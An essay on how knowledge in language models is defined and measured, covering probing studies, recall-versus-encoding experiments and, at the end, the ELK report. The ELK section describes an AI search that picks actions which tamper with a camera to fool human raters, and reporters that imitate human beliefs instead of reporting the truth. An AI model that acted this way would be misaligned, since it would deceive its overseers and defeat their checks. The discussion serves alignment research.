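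### The traces on the computer's case

In *The accumulation of knowledge*, a sequence of posts on the AI Alignment Forum, Flint (2021) tries to define knowledge without assuming any agent, belief or procedure. He asks what physical measurement would test the claim that knowledge is accumulating in a particular region of a closed physical system. He wants an answer that works on an AI system whose own reports he does not trust.

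Mutual information is one possible measure of knowledge, but Flint concludes that it ignores whether information is useful and accessible. For example, a computer in a shipping container might use a camera to find an object and record its location. Over many runs with the object in different places, the computer's memory varies with the location, so the two share mutual information. But the light that reaches the camera also strikes the computer's case, where it excites electrons and breaks chemical bonds, so the case's microscopic state varies with the location too. If mutual information were knowledge, the case might know as much about the object's location as the computer does.

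His other counterexample concerns self-knowledge. A computer that draws a circuit diagram of its own processor seems to be learning something, but its mutual information with itself always equals its own entropy, so the measure cannot be used to detect this learning.

One commenter questioned how much the case really holds. Let $A$ be 0 if the object is on the left and 1 if it is on the right, and let $B$ be an independent disturbance that is equally likely to be 0 or 1. Suppose the trace on the case is $C = A \oplus B$, which is 1 when $A$ and $B$ differ and 0 when they agree. Then

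$$I(A;C) = 0, \qquad I(A;C \mid B) = 1 \text{ bit}.$$

The trace alone gives no information about the object's location, but anyone who also knows the disturbance can recover that location exactly. If the disturbance flips the trace only one time in ten, the trace carries 0.53 bits, the same as the faint mark in the register. How much the case "knows" therefore depends on what else has struck it. This weakens Flint's counterexample but doesn't refute it, because ordinary noise tends to reduce mutual information and seldom eliminates it.

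Another commenter argued that mutual information is basically the right definition of knowledge about the world, and accepted the supposedly absurd conclusion that a rock in orbit would have knowledge of human affairs if light from the Earth had left traces in its atoms. The commenter added that this depends on the level of description, since someone who can examine only the rock's visible features can learn what it is made of and how its largest cracks formed, but nothing about people.

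Flint replied that he might switch off a robot vacuum cleaner if it had acquired a sophisticated understanding of human psychology. He would worry less if it had only video recordings of people, even if they contained all the data needed to derive that understanding. He wants "knowledge" to mean information in a form ready for action, and he concedes that this may stretch the usual sense. Both sides accept that the recordings carry information about people, so they disagree here mainly about which property the word should refer to.

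### The go-kart and the sunken map

Flint's next attempt, in *Knowledge is not just precipitation of action*, identifies knowledge by its effect on an agent's performance, which becomes more sensitive to how the world is. For example, suppose a computer is searching for a satellite and has enough power to transmit only once. At the start, it has about the same chance of success wherever the satellite is. As observations come in, it settles on one position, and by the time it transmits, it would fail if the satellite were anywhere else.

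To test for this, Flint imagines "kidnapping" an agent. An experimenter leaves it in one environment for a while, moves it without warning to another, and compares its performance with what it would have achieved had it been there all along. If $P(e' \mid e)$ is its performance in environment $e'$ after time spent in $e$, its knowledge of $e$ corresponds to the average loss over similar environments:

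$$\mathbb{E}_{e'}\big[P(e' \mid e') - P(e' \mid e)\big].$$

A go-kart might have a computer that uses a camera to plan each turn. If someone replaces a right turn with a left turn just as the kart enters it, the kart performs worse than it would have on an ordinary left turn. A simpler kart drives straight until it hits a wall and then corrects its course. It handles the substituted turn like any other, so its performance loss is zero. If the simpler kart also had a hard drive that recorded every sensor reading, it might share more mutual information with the track than the kart that plans ahead. Its performance loss would still be zero, because its driving would not depend on the recording.

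The test fails in a case where a ship's crew draws an accurate map of a coastline, but the ship sinks before anyone uses the map. The map never affects anyone's performance, yet Flint thinks it would be strange to deny that it is knowledge. He leaves the problem open.

A commenter replied that the argument used "containing knowledge" in two senses. In one, a region contains knowledge whether or not any agent has access to it. In the other, it matters how easily a particular agent can extract that knowledge. If the map counts because someone could have boarded the ship and read it, the hard drive counts too, because someone could remove it from the kart. They differ in how much computation a user needs, since the map shows the coastline directly, while a user of the hard drive would have to work out the shape of the track from raw readings.

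Another comment makes the definition relative to an agent. A region contains knowledge about something, for a given agent, to the extent that the agent can adapt its behaviour to that thing by observing the region rather than the thing itself. Ten thousand hours of video taken from ships would then contain less knowledge of the coast for a navigator than a map would, because the navigator would have to watch the video first. The commenter was unsure how the definition applies to a navigator on the other side of the world, who has no reason to act on the map.

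The result of the kidnapping test for a language model depends on whether the test period starts before or after training. Suppose France moved its capital to Lyon. If the period starts after training, a model with fixed parameters would go on answering "Paris" however long it operated in the changed world, unless someone told it about the move in a prompt. Its loss would be zero. If the period starts before training, a model trained on text from the changed world would answer "Lyon" and outperform the transplanted one, so the loss would be positive. The lookup table gives the same two results if its compilers would have written different entries in the changed world. The test detects whether a system has adapted to its world, but it does not distinguish a system that stores one answer per question from one that has a more general way of producing answers.

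### One cause behind many answers

That difference is central to tacit knowledge as the philosopher Martin Davies defined it in 1990. *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (Budding, 2025) places tacit knowledge between having a rule written down and merely behaving as if one followed it. For example, the behavior of a network that sorts pictures of cats and dogs might fit both the rule "pointy ears mean cat" and the rule "slit pupils mean cat". Its correct answers alone do not show which rule, if either, describes its internal process.

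Davies's main requirement for tacit knowledge is causal systematicity. If several questions call for answers with a common pattern, one internal mechanism must be a common cause of them all. For example, a network has tacit knowledge of the Eiffel Tower's location if the same internal structure produces "Paris" whether someone asks what city the tower is in, where to travel to see it, or which city has it as its main attraction. Davies also requires that the inputs and outputs have meanings, and that related inputs share some property that leads the system to process them through the common cause.

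The lookup table fails because it has a separate entry for every wording of every question. Changing the entry for "Where is the Eiffel Tower?" does not change the answers to the other wordings. If the answers had a common cause, changing that cause would affect them all.

Some databases have the common causes that Davies requires, and others don't. Suppose again that there is a line of descent through 100 people, and that one database derives each ancestor pair on request while another stores all the pairs in advance. They give identical answers until someone deletes a record. Deleting the middle parent row from the first database separates 50 ancestors from 50 descendants, which removes $50 \times 50 = 2{,}500$ pairs. Deleting one stored pair from the second changes only one answer. The second database has more explicit beliefs in Levesque's sense, but only the first has the common causes.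 Because the first database's ancestor rule is written out, its knowledge of that rule is explicit and not merely tacit.

Davies doubted that neural networks could meet his conditions. A network's internal pattern for "coffee" in "drinking coffee" may differ from the one in "a cup of coffee", so there may be no identical property to trigger a common cause. Budding answers that identity is too strict a requirement. Language models represent related words by similar vectors, and similarity may be enough to send related questions through the same processing. She admits that it is difficult to confirm that the processing is the same.

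Budding's main evidence is a 2022 experiment by Kevin Meng and colleagues, who changed parameters in a language model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Most paraphrases of the question about the tower's location also produced "Rome", while answers about other subjects mostly stayed the same. Budding considers this evidence preliminary because neither result was perfect and a later study found that edits elsewhere in the network worked about as well. A successful edit therefore may not show where the common cause is, if there is one.

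The experiment also shows how far Davies's notion is from ordinary knowledge, which must be true. The edit made one internal change that produced the same false answer in many wordings. This is evidence of a common cause, and a false answer can meet the causal requirement. Budding leaves open whether tacit knowledge counts as knowledge. A speaker can follow a grammatical rule without having the concepts to state it, and the internal state involved guides a narrower range of behaviour than a belief does.

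### Five definitions and a platypus

Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024), in *Defining Knowledge*, turned five philosophical definitions of knowledge into conditions that researchers could test on language models. Under these definitions, a model believes a statement if its confidence in that statement is high relative to the alternatives. The researchers also asked 105 people, about half of them philosophers and just over a third computer scientists, how far they agreed with a simple wording of each definition. The shares below combine the two lowest or two highest points on a five-point scale.

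| Definition | A model knows $p$ if | Philosophers | Computer scientists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coherent true belief | $p$ is true, and the model believes $p$, everything that $p$ implies and nothing that implies $p$ is false | 49% disagreed | 52% agreed |
| Justified true belief | $p$ is true, and the model believes it with a justification that people can at least partly interpret | 47% agreed, 34% disagreed | 57% agreed |
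| Knowledge as a basic notion | $p$ is in the model's "knowledge bank" | 84% disagreed | 57% disagreed |
| Intellectual virtue | $p$ is true, and the model believes it from a cause that aims only at truth | 62% agreed | 57% agreed |
| Useful prediction | the model probably meets the first condition for $p$ and for relevant statements that follow from it | 60% disagreed | 31% agreed, 36% disagreed |

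The virtue definition is meant to exclude beliefs that are true by luck. A man mistakes a dog for a sheep and concludes that there is a sheep in the field. He happens to be right, because a real sheep is hidden from view. His belief is true and he has a reason for it, but most philosophers would not call it knowledge. A language model can also be right by luck, for instance when it would give the same answer if an essential part of the question were missing. Fierro and colleagues regard it as an open question how to test whether a model's answer results from anything like intellectual virtue.

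The researchers tested the definitions on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model from Meta, using the statement that platypuses are mammals. The model agreed with the statement and also answered that platypuses have fur and lay eggs, but it answered no when asked whether mammals lay eggs. If platypuses lay eggs and mammals don't, platypuses are not mammals, so the model does not have coherent true belief. When asked for a step-by-step explanation, the model listed the features of mammals and identified platypuses as an egg-laying exception. The researchers accepted this as a justification, so the model knows that platypuses are mammals under the definition that requires justification. It also knows this under the predictive definition, since "mammals don't lay eggs" is right about nearly all mammals.

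The negative verdict depends on reading "mammals do not lay eggs" as a claim without exceptions. Many people would say this in conversation, and nobody would conclude that they don't know what a platypus is. The definition is also too demanding for any real believer. In classical logic, every statement implies every mathematical theorem, because no situation makes the statement true and the theorem false. To know that platypuses are mammals, a person would therefore have to believe every theorem, which is logical omniscience again. Fierro and colleagues recommend testing a sample of implications, which in practice brings the definition close to the predictive one.

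The justified-belief verdict relies on an explanation that the system gave in reply to a separate prompt, so the explanation does not show what produced the original answer. A lookup table could contain an equally good explanation as one more entry.

### Where the accounts predict different behaviour

Some of these disagreements are about how to use the word "knowledge". Popper and Dretske would classify the unread logarithms differently, but both could accept that the figures are correct, that nobody has formed a belief from them and that a reader could use them. No experiment would decide between the two classifications, and Popper says it is of no interest whether he is entitled to call the figures knowledge. The platypus verdicts are likewise different labels for the same set of replies, and people who choose different labels can still agree about how the model will answer the next question.

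If a single internal state produces all of a model's answers about the Eiffel Tower, one change to that state should alter all of them, including answers to wordings nobody has tried, whereas a change should affect only one answer if the model has memorised each separately. Causal tests on networks can check these predictions. Such tests are unnecessary for a lookup table of realistic size, because an examiner can ask it something its compilers left out.

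Dretske's causal requirement also has testable consequences, but they concern how a system reached its current state. If accurate information caused a model's belief about a capital city, training it instead on equally accurate text from a world with a different capital should produce a different belief. If the model reached its answer by accident, there is no reason to expect this difference. The distinction between algorithmic knowledge and implicit belief affects what we can expect a system to output within a given time. For example, two databases can imply the same ancestors for a person when only one has a procedure that finds them.

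The survey also asked whether language models have knowledge now. Among philosophers, 11% said yes and 54% said no, while computer scientists were split, with 34% saying yes and 31% no. More respondents said that such models could have knowledge in theory (24% of philosophers and 55% of computer scientists). Fierro and colleagues suggest that the two groups rely on slightly different definitions. The samples were small, with each computer scientist accounting for nearly three percentage points, and consisted of volunteers recruited through mailing lists and the researchers' contacts. The survey didn't ask anyone to predict what a model would do, so a philosopher who answered no and a computer scientist who answered yes may have expected the same behaviour.

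## Facts a language model stores but does not produce when asked

In *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (2019), Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues proposed querying a language model much like a database. Their test, LAMA, turns facts from existing databases into statements with a missing word, such as "Dante was born in ___". The model ranks every word in a fixed vocabulary for the gap, and it scores well if the correct word comes near the top.

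Early models could fill a fair number of these gaps. *CoLAKE* (2020) compares several of them on a shared vocabulary of about 18,000 tokens. BERT, a Google model trained to fill gaps in text, ranked the correct word first for 32.5% of facts from Wikidata, a large general database, but for only 11.4% of facts about people's birth dates, birthplaces and places of death.

Small changes to a prompt often changed the answer. According to a review, *Relational World Knowledge Representation in Contextual Language Models* (2021), BERT models typically gave inconsistent answers to paraphrases of the same prompt, and their accuracy dropped steeply when researchers added irrelevant statements or negations. *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models* (2019) describes adding a single misleading word before the prompt, as in "Talk? Birds can ___". The added word is irrelevant to birds,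 but BERT uses all the surrounding text to predict the missing word.

A wrong answer on LAMA may therefore reflect the prompt's wording rather than a missing fact. *Towards Interpreting Language Models* (2024) notes that researchers extracted more facts with trained probes than with plain prompting. LAMA scores can also overstate what a model stores. The 2021 review reports that BERT could guess some answers from superficial cues. For instance, an Italian-sounding name makes Italy a reasonable guess for someone's birthplace.

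### Storage without rows

In the family database, the fact that Abe is Homer's parent is stored in a specific place, where a user can find, change or delete it. *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (Brink, Boer and Ulmer, 2026) states that no single parameter in a language model encodes a fact. Recall emerges from patterns spread over many activations. *LUMOS* (Ye, Kim and colleagues, 2026) similarly describes the model as reconstructing a fact each time instead of retrieving it.

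A much simplified memory illustrates the difference. Let the vectors $k_1$ and $k_2$ represent two questions, and let $a$ and $b$ represent their answers. A single grid of numbers, $W$, can store both pairs, and multiplying it by a cue $q$ gives an output:

$$W = a\,k_1^\top + b\,k_2^\top, \qquad Wq = (k_1 \cdot q)\,a + (k_2 \cdot q)\,b.$$

If $k_1 = (0.6, 0.8)$ and $k_2 = (0.8, -0.6)$, the first column of $W$ is $0.6a + 0.8b$ and the second is $0.8a - 0.6b$, so neither column holds either answer by itself. The cue $k_1$ still returns exactly $a$. But if a different wording of the first question produces the cue $(1, 0)$, the output is $0.6a + 0.8b$, which gives the wrong answer more weight than the right one. $W$ is unchanged, and the original wording would still return $a$.

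A real model has many such grids, with other operations between them, and its vectors have thousands of entries. It may also learn during training to turn different wordings into similar cues, depending partly on the text it is trained on.

### Memorized biographies that questions could not reach

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, tested this using generated biographies of 100,000 fictional people. Each biography had six sentences giving the person's birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and place of work. Because the researchers created all the training text, they knew exactly which facts it contained and in what form.

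They first trained a small model from scratch on the biographies alone. They then trained it on questions and answers about half of the people, such as "What is the birth city of Anya Briar Forger?" Finally, they asked it the same kinds of question about the other half. Its training had included these people's biographies but no questions about them.

When each person had a single biography with the sentences in a fixed order, the model memorized the text almost perfectly. Given a biography up to the point where a fact began, it predicted the next token correctly more than 99% of the time. It also learned the answers to questions about the first half of the people, but it correctly answered only 9.7% of questions about the other half. More than half of these correct answers were birth dates, which always came directly after the name and which the model got right for 33% of people. A larger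 model, with 682 million parameters and 1,350 passes through the biographies, did not solve the problem.

Retelling the same facts in different ways made a large difference:

| Biographies in training | Accuracy on questions about the other half |
|---|---|
| One per person, fixed order | 9.7% |
| One per person, shuffled once | 4.4% |
| The same sentences in five shuffled orders | 70% |
| Five wordings, fixed order | 41% |
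| Five wordings, shuffled | 96.6% |
| One per person, fixed order, mixed with questions from the start | 86.6% |

To find out why, Allen-Zhu and Li trained probes to predict each fact from the model's activations at different points in a biography. When the model had trained on one fixed biography per person, a probe for the employer was right about 2% of the time until the token just before the employer's name, where accuracy jumped to nearly 100%. When it had trained on five reworded and shuffled biographies per person, probes were nearly perfect as soon as the model had read the person's name.

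This suggests that the first model had linked the employer to the preceding sentences and not to the person. A question gives only the name, so it leaves out most of the text that would prompt the model to produce the employer. The model still stores the fact, and someone could presumably retrieve it by typing the opening words of the biography and having the model generate the rest.

When only some people's biographies were retold in varied ways, accuracy also rose for people who had just one biography. The model had evidently learned something general about attaching facts to names, which helped with facts that appeared in only one form.

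Well-known facts appear on the internet in many wordings, so large commercial models should have less trouble with them. If the experiment is a good guide, such models should have the most trouble with facts that few texts mention.

### One fact, two directions

Access can also depend on the direction of the question, as with the model that can answer where Oasis first played but not which band first played at the Boardwalk club. Berglund and colleagues called this pattern the reversal curse. The same could happen to a model trained on a Wikipedia article that introduces the Scottish band Love and Money and then names Bobby Paterson as the bassist who formed it with three former members of Friends Again. The model might name Paterson when asked which bassist formed Love and Money, but fail to name the band when asked which one Paterson formed.

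A database row that lists Abe as Homer's parent can be used to look up either Homer's parent or Abe's child. Next-token prediction works in only one direction. The article trains a model to produce "Bobby Paterson" after a description of the band, but not to produce "Love and Money" after a description of Paterson. The simplified memory has the same limitation, since it returns $a$ for the cue $k_1$ but does not in general return $k_1$ for the cue $a$.

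### Separating storage from recall

Calderon and colleagues apply their definitions of encoding and knowing a fact to 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and 13 models. For each fact, they use two cues that resemble training text. One is the article, cut off just before the answer, for the model to continue. The other is the same passage with its unfinished sentence replaced by a question. They also ask four questions without the passage. Two follow the article's direction and two reverse it, and each pair has one formal and one conversational wording.

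The model gives eight answers to each task, and a second model grades them. If $c_q$ answers to task $q$ are correct and $i_q$ are incorrect, the grade is

$$g(q) = \frac{c_q}{c_q + i_q}.$$

Partly correct answers and answers that the grader cannot assess do not count. Writing $\mathcal{E}_f$ for the two cues and $Q_f$ for the four questions about a fact $f$, the definitions are

$$\text{encodes } f \iff \exists\, q \in \mathcal{E}_f:\ g(q) > 0.5,$$

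$$\text{knows } f \iff \forall\, q \in Q_f:\ g(q) > 0.5.$$

A fact therefore counts as encoded if one cue succeeds, but it counts as known only if the model answers all four questions correctly. Calderon and colleagues test knowledge with and without "thinking", the text a model generates before its final answer. They test encoding only without thinking, to reduce the chance that the model works out the answer from other facts.

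Suppose an invented article about the Halden Clock names Ida Marrow as its maker, and a model gets these results without thinking:

| Task | Correct | Incorrect | Not counted | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continue the article | 3 | 5 | 0 | 0.38 |
| Article followed by a question | 6 | 2 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Who made the clock? (formal) | 7 | 1 | 0 | 0.88 |
| Who made the clock? (conversational) | 5 | 2 | 1 | 0.71 |
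| Which clock did Marrow make? (formal) | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Which clock did Marrow make? (conversational) | 5 | 3 | 0 | 0.63 |

The model encodes the fact because its score on the second cue exceeds the threshold. It does not count as knowing the fact because it scores exactly 0.5 on one question, where one more correct answer would have changed the result. If the model passes all four questions with thinking, the fact's profile is "recall with thinking".

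The five profiles, with the percentage of facts in each for four of the models, are:

| Profile | Encoded? | Known? | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5 | Gemma 3 27B | Gemma 3 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct recall | Yes | Without thinking | 72.2 | 61.6 | 36.2 | 0.9 |
| Recall with thinking | Yes | Only with thinking | 14.9 | 21.5 | 8.6 | 0.5 |
| Recall failure | Yes | No | 10.9 | 12.2 | 31.6 | 13.0 |
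| Inference without encoding | No | Only with thinking | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Encoding failure | No | No | 1.6 | 4.0 | 23.1 | 85.2 |

Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5, then among the strongest models, encoded 95–98% of the facts. When they answered without thinking, they failed to recall 25–33% of them according to the paper's introduction, or 26–34% according to its results. In Google's Gemma models, encoding failures fell from 85% at 1 billion parameters to 23% at 27 billion, while recall failures rose from 13% to 32%.

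Gemini 3 Pro encoded rare facts almost as often as common ones but directly recalled fewer of those it encoded, which fits the pattern that the fictional biographies suggested. It encoded 94.5% of facts from the least visited fifth of the Wikipedia pages and 99.5% from the most visited fifth. Of the facts it encoded, it directly recalled 63.3% and 84.6% respectively.

In models trained to think before answering, thinking recovered 40–65% of the facts they encoded but did not directly recall, and at most 20% of the facts they did not encode. It is not obvious why thinking should help, since these questions need no chain of reasoning.

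Thinking made these models more consistently correct, which would not happen if it only made their answers more varied and so more likely to include a right one. Consistency fell in the Gemma models, which think only when a prompt asks them to, so variety may explain some of their improvement. Calderon and colleagues favour the explanation that the text generated during thinking acts as a better cue. For example, a model might write about a band's early years in Manchester before naming the club where it first played. They accept that the results do not rule out inference, since a model that lacks one fact may also lack the related facts needed to infer it.

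### A generous cue and a strict standard

The encoding test can overestimate storage if the cue gives away the answer. The passages have a median length of 100 words. Suppose a passage describes a physicist who was born in Vienna and taught there all her life, and stops just before the name of her university. "University of Vienna" would be a good guess even for a model that had never read about her.

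Calderon and colleagues used a language model to select answers that were neither trivial nor guessable. Gemma 3 1B was given the same passages and encoded only about 14% of the facts, so a fluent reader usually cannot work out the answer from the passage alone. A larger model may guess better, however. Ye and colleagues gave OLMo 2 models multiple-choice questions about events after the models' release, keeping only questions that every model consistently failed without answer options. The 7-billion-parameter model still chose correctly 33–34% of the time, and the 32-billion-parameter model about 44%.

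A better check would apply the encoding test to facts the model could not have read, such as invented facts or very recent events. The share of these that it completed would estimate how often the cue allows a guess. Without this comparison, the test cannot rule out that some of the 95–98% are guesses.

The standard for knowledge, which requires a model to pass all four questions about a fact, may be too strict. Of the facts it encoded, GPT-5 passed both questions in the article's direction for 82.9%, both reverse questions for 74%, and all four for about 65%. It therefore passed both questions in at least one direction for about 92%. If passing in either direction were enough, the share of encoded facts that GPT-5 failed to recall without thinking would fall from about 35% to about 8%.

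Brink and colleagues use a similarly lenient rule, counting an entity as known if any of three prompts elicits it. They needed examples in which the model could not be drawing on memory, so labeling a known fact "unknown" would have been a worse mistake than the reverse. The stricter standard is more informative for someone who wants to know which band Paterson formed, because a model that can answer only the opposite question doesn't help them.

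Chance also favours encoding over knowledge when one requires any success and the other requires them all. Imagine a model that is right 60% of the time on every task, with or without the passage. If its answers are independent, it gets more than half of eight answers right with a probability of about 0.59. The chance that it passes at least one of two cues is therefore

$$1 - (1 - 0.59)^2 \approx 0.84 \text{ (rounding at the end)},$$

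while the chance that it passes all four questions is about $0.59^4 \approx 0.12$. The test would report a large gap between encoding and knowledge although the model had equal access in every form.

This effect nearly disappears for a model that is right 90% of the time, which would pass all four questions with a probability of about 0.98. Calderon and colleagues found that the strongest models encoded nearly all the facts even with a threshold of 0.99. These models were almost always right on at least one cue, so lucky passes near the threshold cannot explain much of their high encoding rate.

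Wording mattered less than it had for BERT. Calderon and colleagues made 104 comparisons between formal and conversational versions of their questions and found no significant difference in any. But those tests compared overall success rates, which would stay the same if rewording made a model miss some facts and produce as many others.

They also found that reverse questions were no harder than direct ones when the model could choose from four options. They take this as evidence that models store the association in both directions and have trouble only with recall. However, the options can also help a model guess. In their example about Paterson, the question mentions former members of Friends Again, and Friends Again is one of the four options. Someone who had never heard of any of the bands could rule it out, which raises the chance of a correct guess from 25% to 33%. The more often this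 happens in the full set, the less the multiple-choice result shows.

### Ranking answers from inside the model

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, look for stored facts by ranking possible answers instead of grading the ones a model gives. For a question $q$, let $\Omega$ be the set of all pairs that combine a correct answer $a$ with an incorrect answer $\tilde a$. A scoring method $S$ gives each answer a number, and the model's knowledge according to that method is the share of pairs in which the correct answer scores higher:

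$$K_q(S) = \frac{1}{|\Omega|} \sum_{(a,\tilde a) \in \Omega} \mathbb{1}\big[S(q,a) > S(q,\tilde a)\big].$$

Three of Gekhman and colleagues' methods use only output probabilities. The first uses the probability that the model generates the answer, the second adjusts this for the answer's length, and the third uses the probability that the model calls a proposed answer correct. The internal method is a linear probe, which takes the model's activations for a question and a proposed answer. They trained the probe on other questions, mostly ones the model could answer, with one correct and one incorrect answer to each.

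They tested three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. For each question, they sampled 1,000 answers and added the correct one if it was missing. One question asked which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus whose name includes the name of a BMW engine. Gemma 2 9B produced these scores:

| Answer | Correct? | Probability of generating it | Probability of calling it correct | Probe |
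|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | ≈0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | ≈0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | No | ≈0 | ≈0 | 0.002 |
| **Pairs in the right order** | | **3 of 8** | **5 of 8** | **8 of 8** |

The probe ranks both correct answers above all the others but gives each a probability below one half. A perfect ranking therefore does not mean that the probe would classify a correct answer as correct when scoring it alone.

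For every model and question type, the probe ordered more pairs correctly than any of the output-based methods. On average, it scored 40% higher than the best of them in relative terms (for example, 0.70 rather than 0.50). The gap ranged from 14% for Llama 3 to 57% for Gemma 2, so these models differ greatly in how much of what the probe finds also appears in their output.

For some questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every incorrect one even though none of the 1,000 sampled answers was correct. Gekhman and colleagues reported this for 9% of questions in their introduction and for 7.2% in a later count, which also required the model to give the correct answer a probability below 1%. Choosing the sampled answer that the probe ranked highest raised accuracy only from 21.2% to 23.7%. Accuracy reached 32.0% when the correct answer was added to any set of samples that lacked it.

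The added answer is the only correct one, but it is also the only one the model did not generate, so the probe might rank it first for either reason. One could test this by adding a wrong answer that the model also did not generate, such as someone else's spouse, and seeing how often the probe ranks it first. Like any trained probe, this one may also contribute information of its own.

Ye and colleagues address the separate question of whether the model had encountered the facts at all. OLMo 2's training text is public, so they could select entities that occur in it exactly once. Linear probes scored 84% on facts about these entities, while the models expressed only 54% of the facts, and the gap narrowed in larger models. Subtracting one figure from the other would be misleading, because the first measures how well a classifier separates cases and the second measures how often a model answers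 correctly.

### Whether a better prompt would be enough

Gekhman and colleagues define knowledge as hidden only if an internal method, which uses the model's activations, outperforms every possible output-based method, but they could test only three output-based methods. The choice among these matters, because asking the model to judge a proposed answer did better than the other two in every setting.

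Calderon and colleagues suggest that facts that seem accessible only from inside a model may need only the right context to be produced. Their results make this plausible for models of similar size. Gemma 3 12B encoded 64% of the Wikipedia facts but directly recalled only 24% without thinking, so a passage from the article often drew out an answer that plain questions did not reliably elicit. Gekhman and colleagues drew all 1,000 samples for a question from the same short prompt, so their sampling did not test whether a better cue would elicit the answer.

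The two studies use different models and different facts, so they do not settle the matter. A more direct test would take the facts that Gekhman and colleagues' models never produced and ask the models for each one after showing them the opening of an article that contains it, with invented facts as a check on guessing. If the models then answered correctly, an investigator could recover those facts without using the models' activations. If they still failed while the probe succeeded, the case for hidden knowledge would be stronger, though another prompt might still work.

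## Training a model to report what it knows

Even if a model can recall a fact, it may give a different answer because its training rewarded that answer. One remedy is to train the model on questions whose answers people can check, in the hope that it will stay accurate on questions they can't. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center often called ELK, explains how this could fail.

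### The diamond and the camera

Their example is a vault that protects a diamond. It has a camera, many other sensors, and actuators that can work together in ways too complicated for a person to follow. The AI system that operates the vault relies on a predictor, a model that takes the camera's footage so far and a proposed sequence of actions, and predicts the video the camera would show if the vault carried out those actions. People rate these videos, another model learns to predict their ratings, and a search program chooses the actions whose predicted video that model rates highest.

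Some actions would stop a thief, but others would let the thief swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera, and the video would look just as good. The search evaluates actions only by the video, so it doesn't favor the ones that keep the diamond safe. Extra cameras would make tampering harder, but a sufficiently powerful search might find actions that fool those too.

Christiano and colleagues argue that the predictor must in some sense know about the tampering, because otherwise it could not predict the video from a camera that no longer shows the room. This is plausible but not certain, since a predictor might have learned only that the picture stays the same after certain actions. If its state does contain information about the tampering, that information is latent, because the predictor ordinarily outputs only video.

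"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" considers extracting what a predictor knows by adding a reporter, an extra set of output layers that uses the predictor's internal computation to answer questions in words. If the reporter honestly answered "no" when asked whether a diamond would still be on its pedestal after a plan was carried out, people could reject the plan without understanding how the diamond would be stolen.

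### Two reporters with the same score

People can train the reporter only on cases they understand. They might have a weak AI system operate the vault, so that any tampering is obvious, and label each video themselves. The reporter then has to handle plans that people can't follow.

To compare what the reporter might learn, Christiano and colleagues assume that the predictor and the people both reason with Bayesian networks. A Bayesian network is a set of variables joined by arrows, in which each variable's probabilities depend on the variables with arrows pointing to it. The predictor's network might have a variable for what is at each point in space, while a person's network might have a single variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the vault" and "in the robber's pack".

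A direct translator finds the points that contain the diamond and reports the matching value in the person's terms. A human simulator uses only the actions and the predicted video. It works out what a person who saw them would believe, and gives that as its answer. For example:

| What happens | What the video shows | Person's answer | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In training, nobody enters the vault | Diamond on its pedestal | Safe | Safe | Safe |
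| In training, a thief takes the diamond in full view | Empty pedestal | Stolen | Stolen | Stolen |
| In training, a thief tapes a crooked photograph over the lens | Edge of the photograph | Stolen | Stolen | Stolen |
| After training, a thief replaces the camera feed without a trace | Diamond on its pedestal | Safe (wrong) | Stolen | Safe |

The two reporters differ only in the last row, which isn't in the training data. Let $s_i$ be the predictor's state in training case $i$, $v_i$ the video, $a_i$ the actions and $q_i$ the question. The label is the person's answer, $h(q_i, v_i, a_i)$, so a reporter $R$ makes

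$$L(R) = \sum_i \mathbb{1}\big[R(q_i, s_i) \neq h(q_i, v_i, a_i)\big]$$

errors in training. The human simulator makes none, because it computes $h$. The direct translator makes an error wherever the person's label disagrees with the predictor's state. If people mislabel 30 of 10,000 cases that the predictor has right, training counts 30 errors against the translator and none against the simulator. Correcting those labels only produces a tie.

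### Attempts to break the tie

Christiano and colleagues look for a solution by playing a game in which a "builder" proposes a training method and a "breaker" describes a situation in which the method would fail.

The builder might include cases that fool an observer but whose true answer someone else knows. For instance, a person could operate the vault, try to deceive the observers, and supply the labels. Suppose a person could think of 100 weaknesses in the camera's software. The operator exploits one of them, while an observer checks only three others and sees nothing wrong. A reporter that imitates the observer gets the answer wrong. But a reporter that simulates a more thorough person, who checks all 100, would match the operator's labels and still miss an attack that relies on physics no person understands.

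AI assistants might teach people that physics. The breaker replies that explaining everything the predictor has learned could take far more computation than training the predictor did, and Christiano and colleagues want a method that adds only a little computation.

People might instead adopt the predictor's own model of the world, but that model might contain no variable for a diamond. This is an ontology mismatch, a difference between the objects and properties that two models use to represent the world. Suppose people attribute flu to miasma, or bad air, and ask a system whose model contains viruses whether there was miasma at a party. If ten guests caught flu there, "yes" conveys something true, because people use the word for whatever makes guests fall ill together. But if someone poisoned the guests, the answer should be "no". Christiano and colleagues think such questions are too ambiguous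 to test a reporter fairly. They concentrate on questions that have a clear answer even if the predictor represents only atoms, such as whether the diamond is in the room.

Another approach is to penalise the reporter for something besides wrong answers, so that training favours the translator. A penalty on complexity might eliminate the human simulator, because a simulator has to contain a whole model of how people reason, while a translator only has to define a few human concepts in the predictor's terms. But if the predictor's model is large and strange enough, defining "diamond" in those terms could be more complicated than modelling a person. A penalty on computing time has a similar weakness.

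A cleverer penalty targets reporters that would work with many different predictors, since a translator depends on how one particular predictor represents the world, while a simulator needs only a video. The breaker responds with a reporter that checks whether it is attached to the expected predictor, simulates a person if it is, and gives nonsense answers if it isn't. Its answers depend on details of the predictor's state without revealing what that state contains about the diamond.

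The builder could also compare answers across cases. It is suspicious if a reporter mentions obvious tampering but doesn't mention it in a nearly identical case where people would miss it. A simulator might also keep its answers consistent, but Christiano and colleagues think it quite possible that some check of this kind would require much more computation from a simulator than from a translator.

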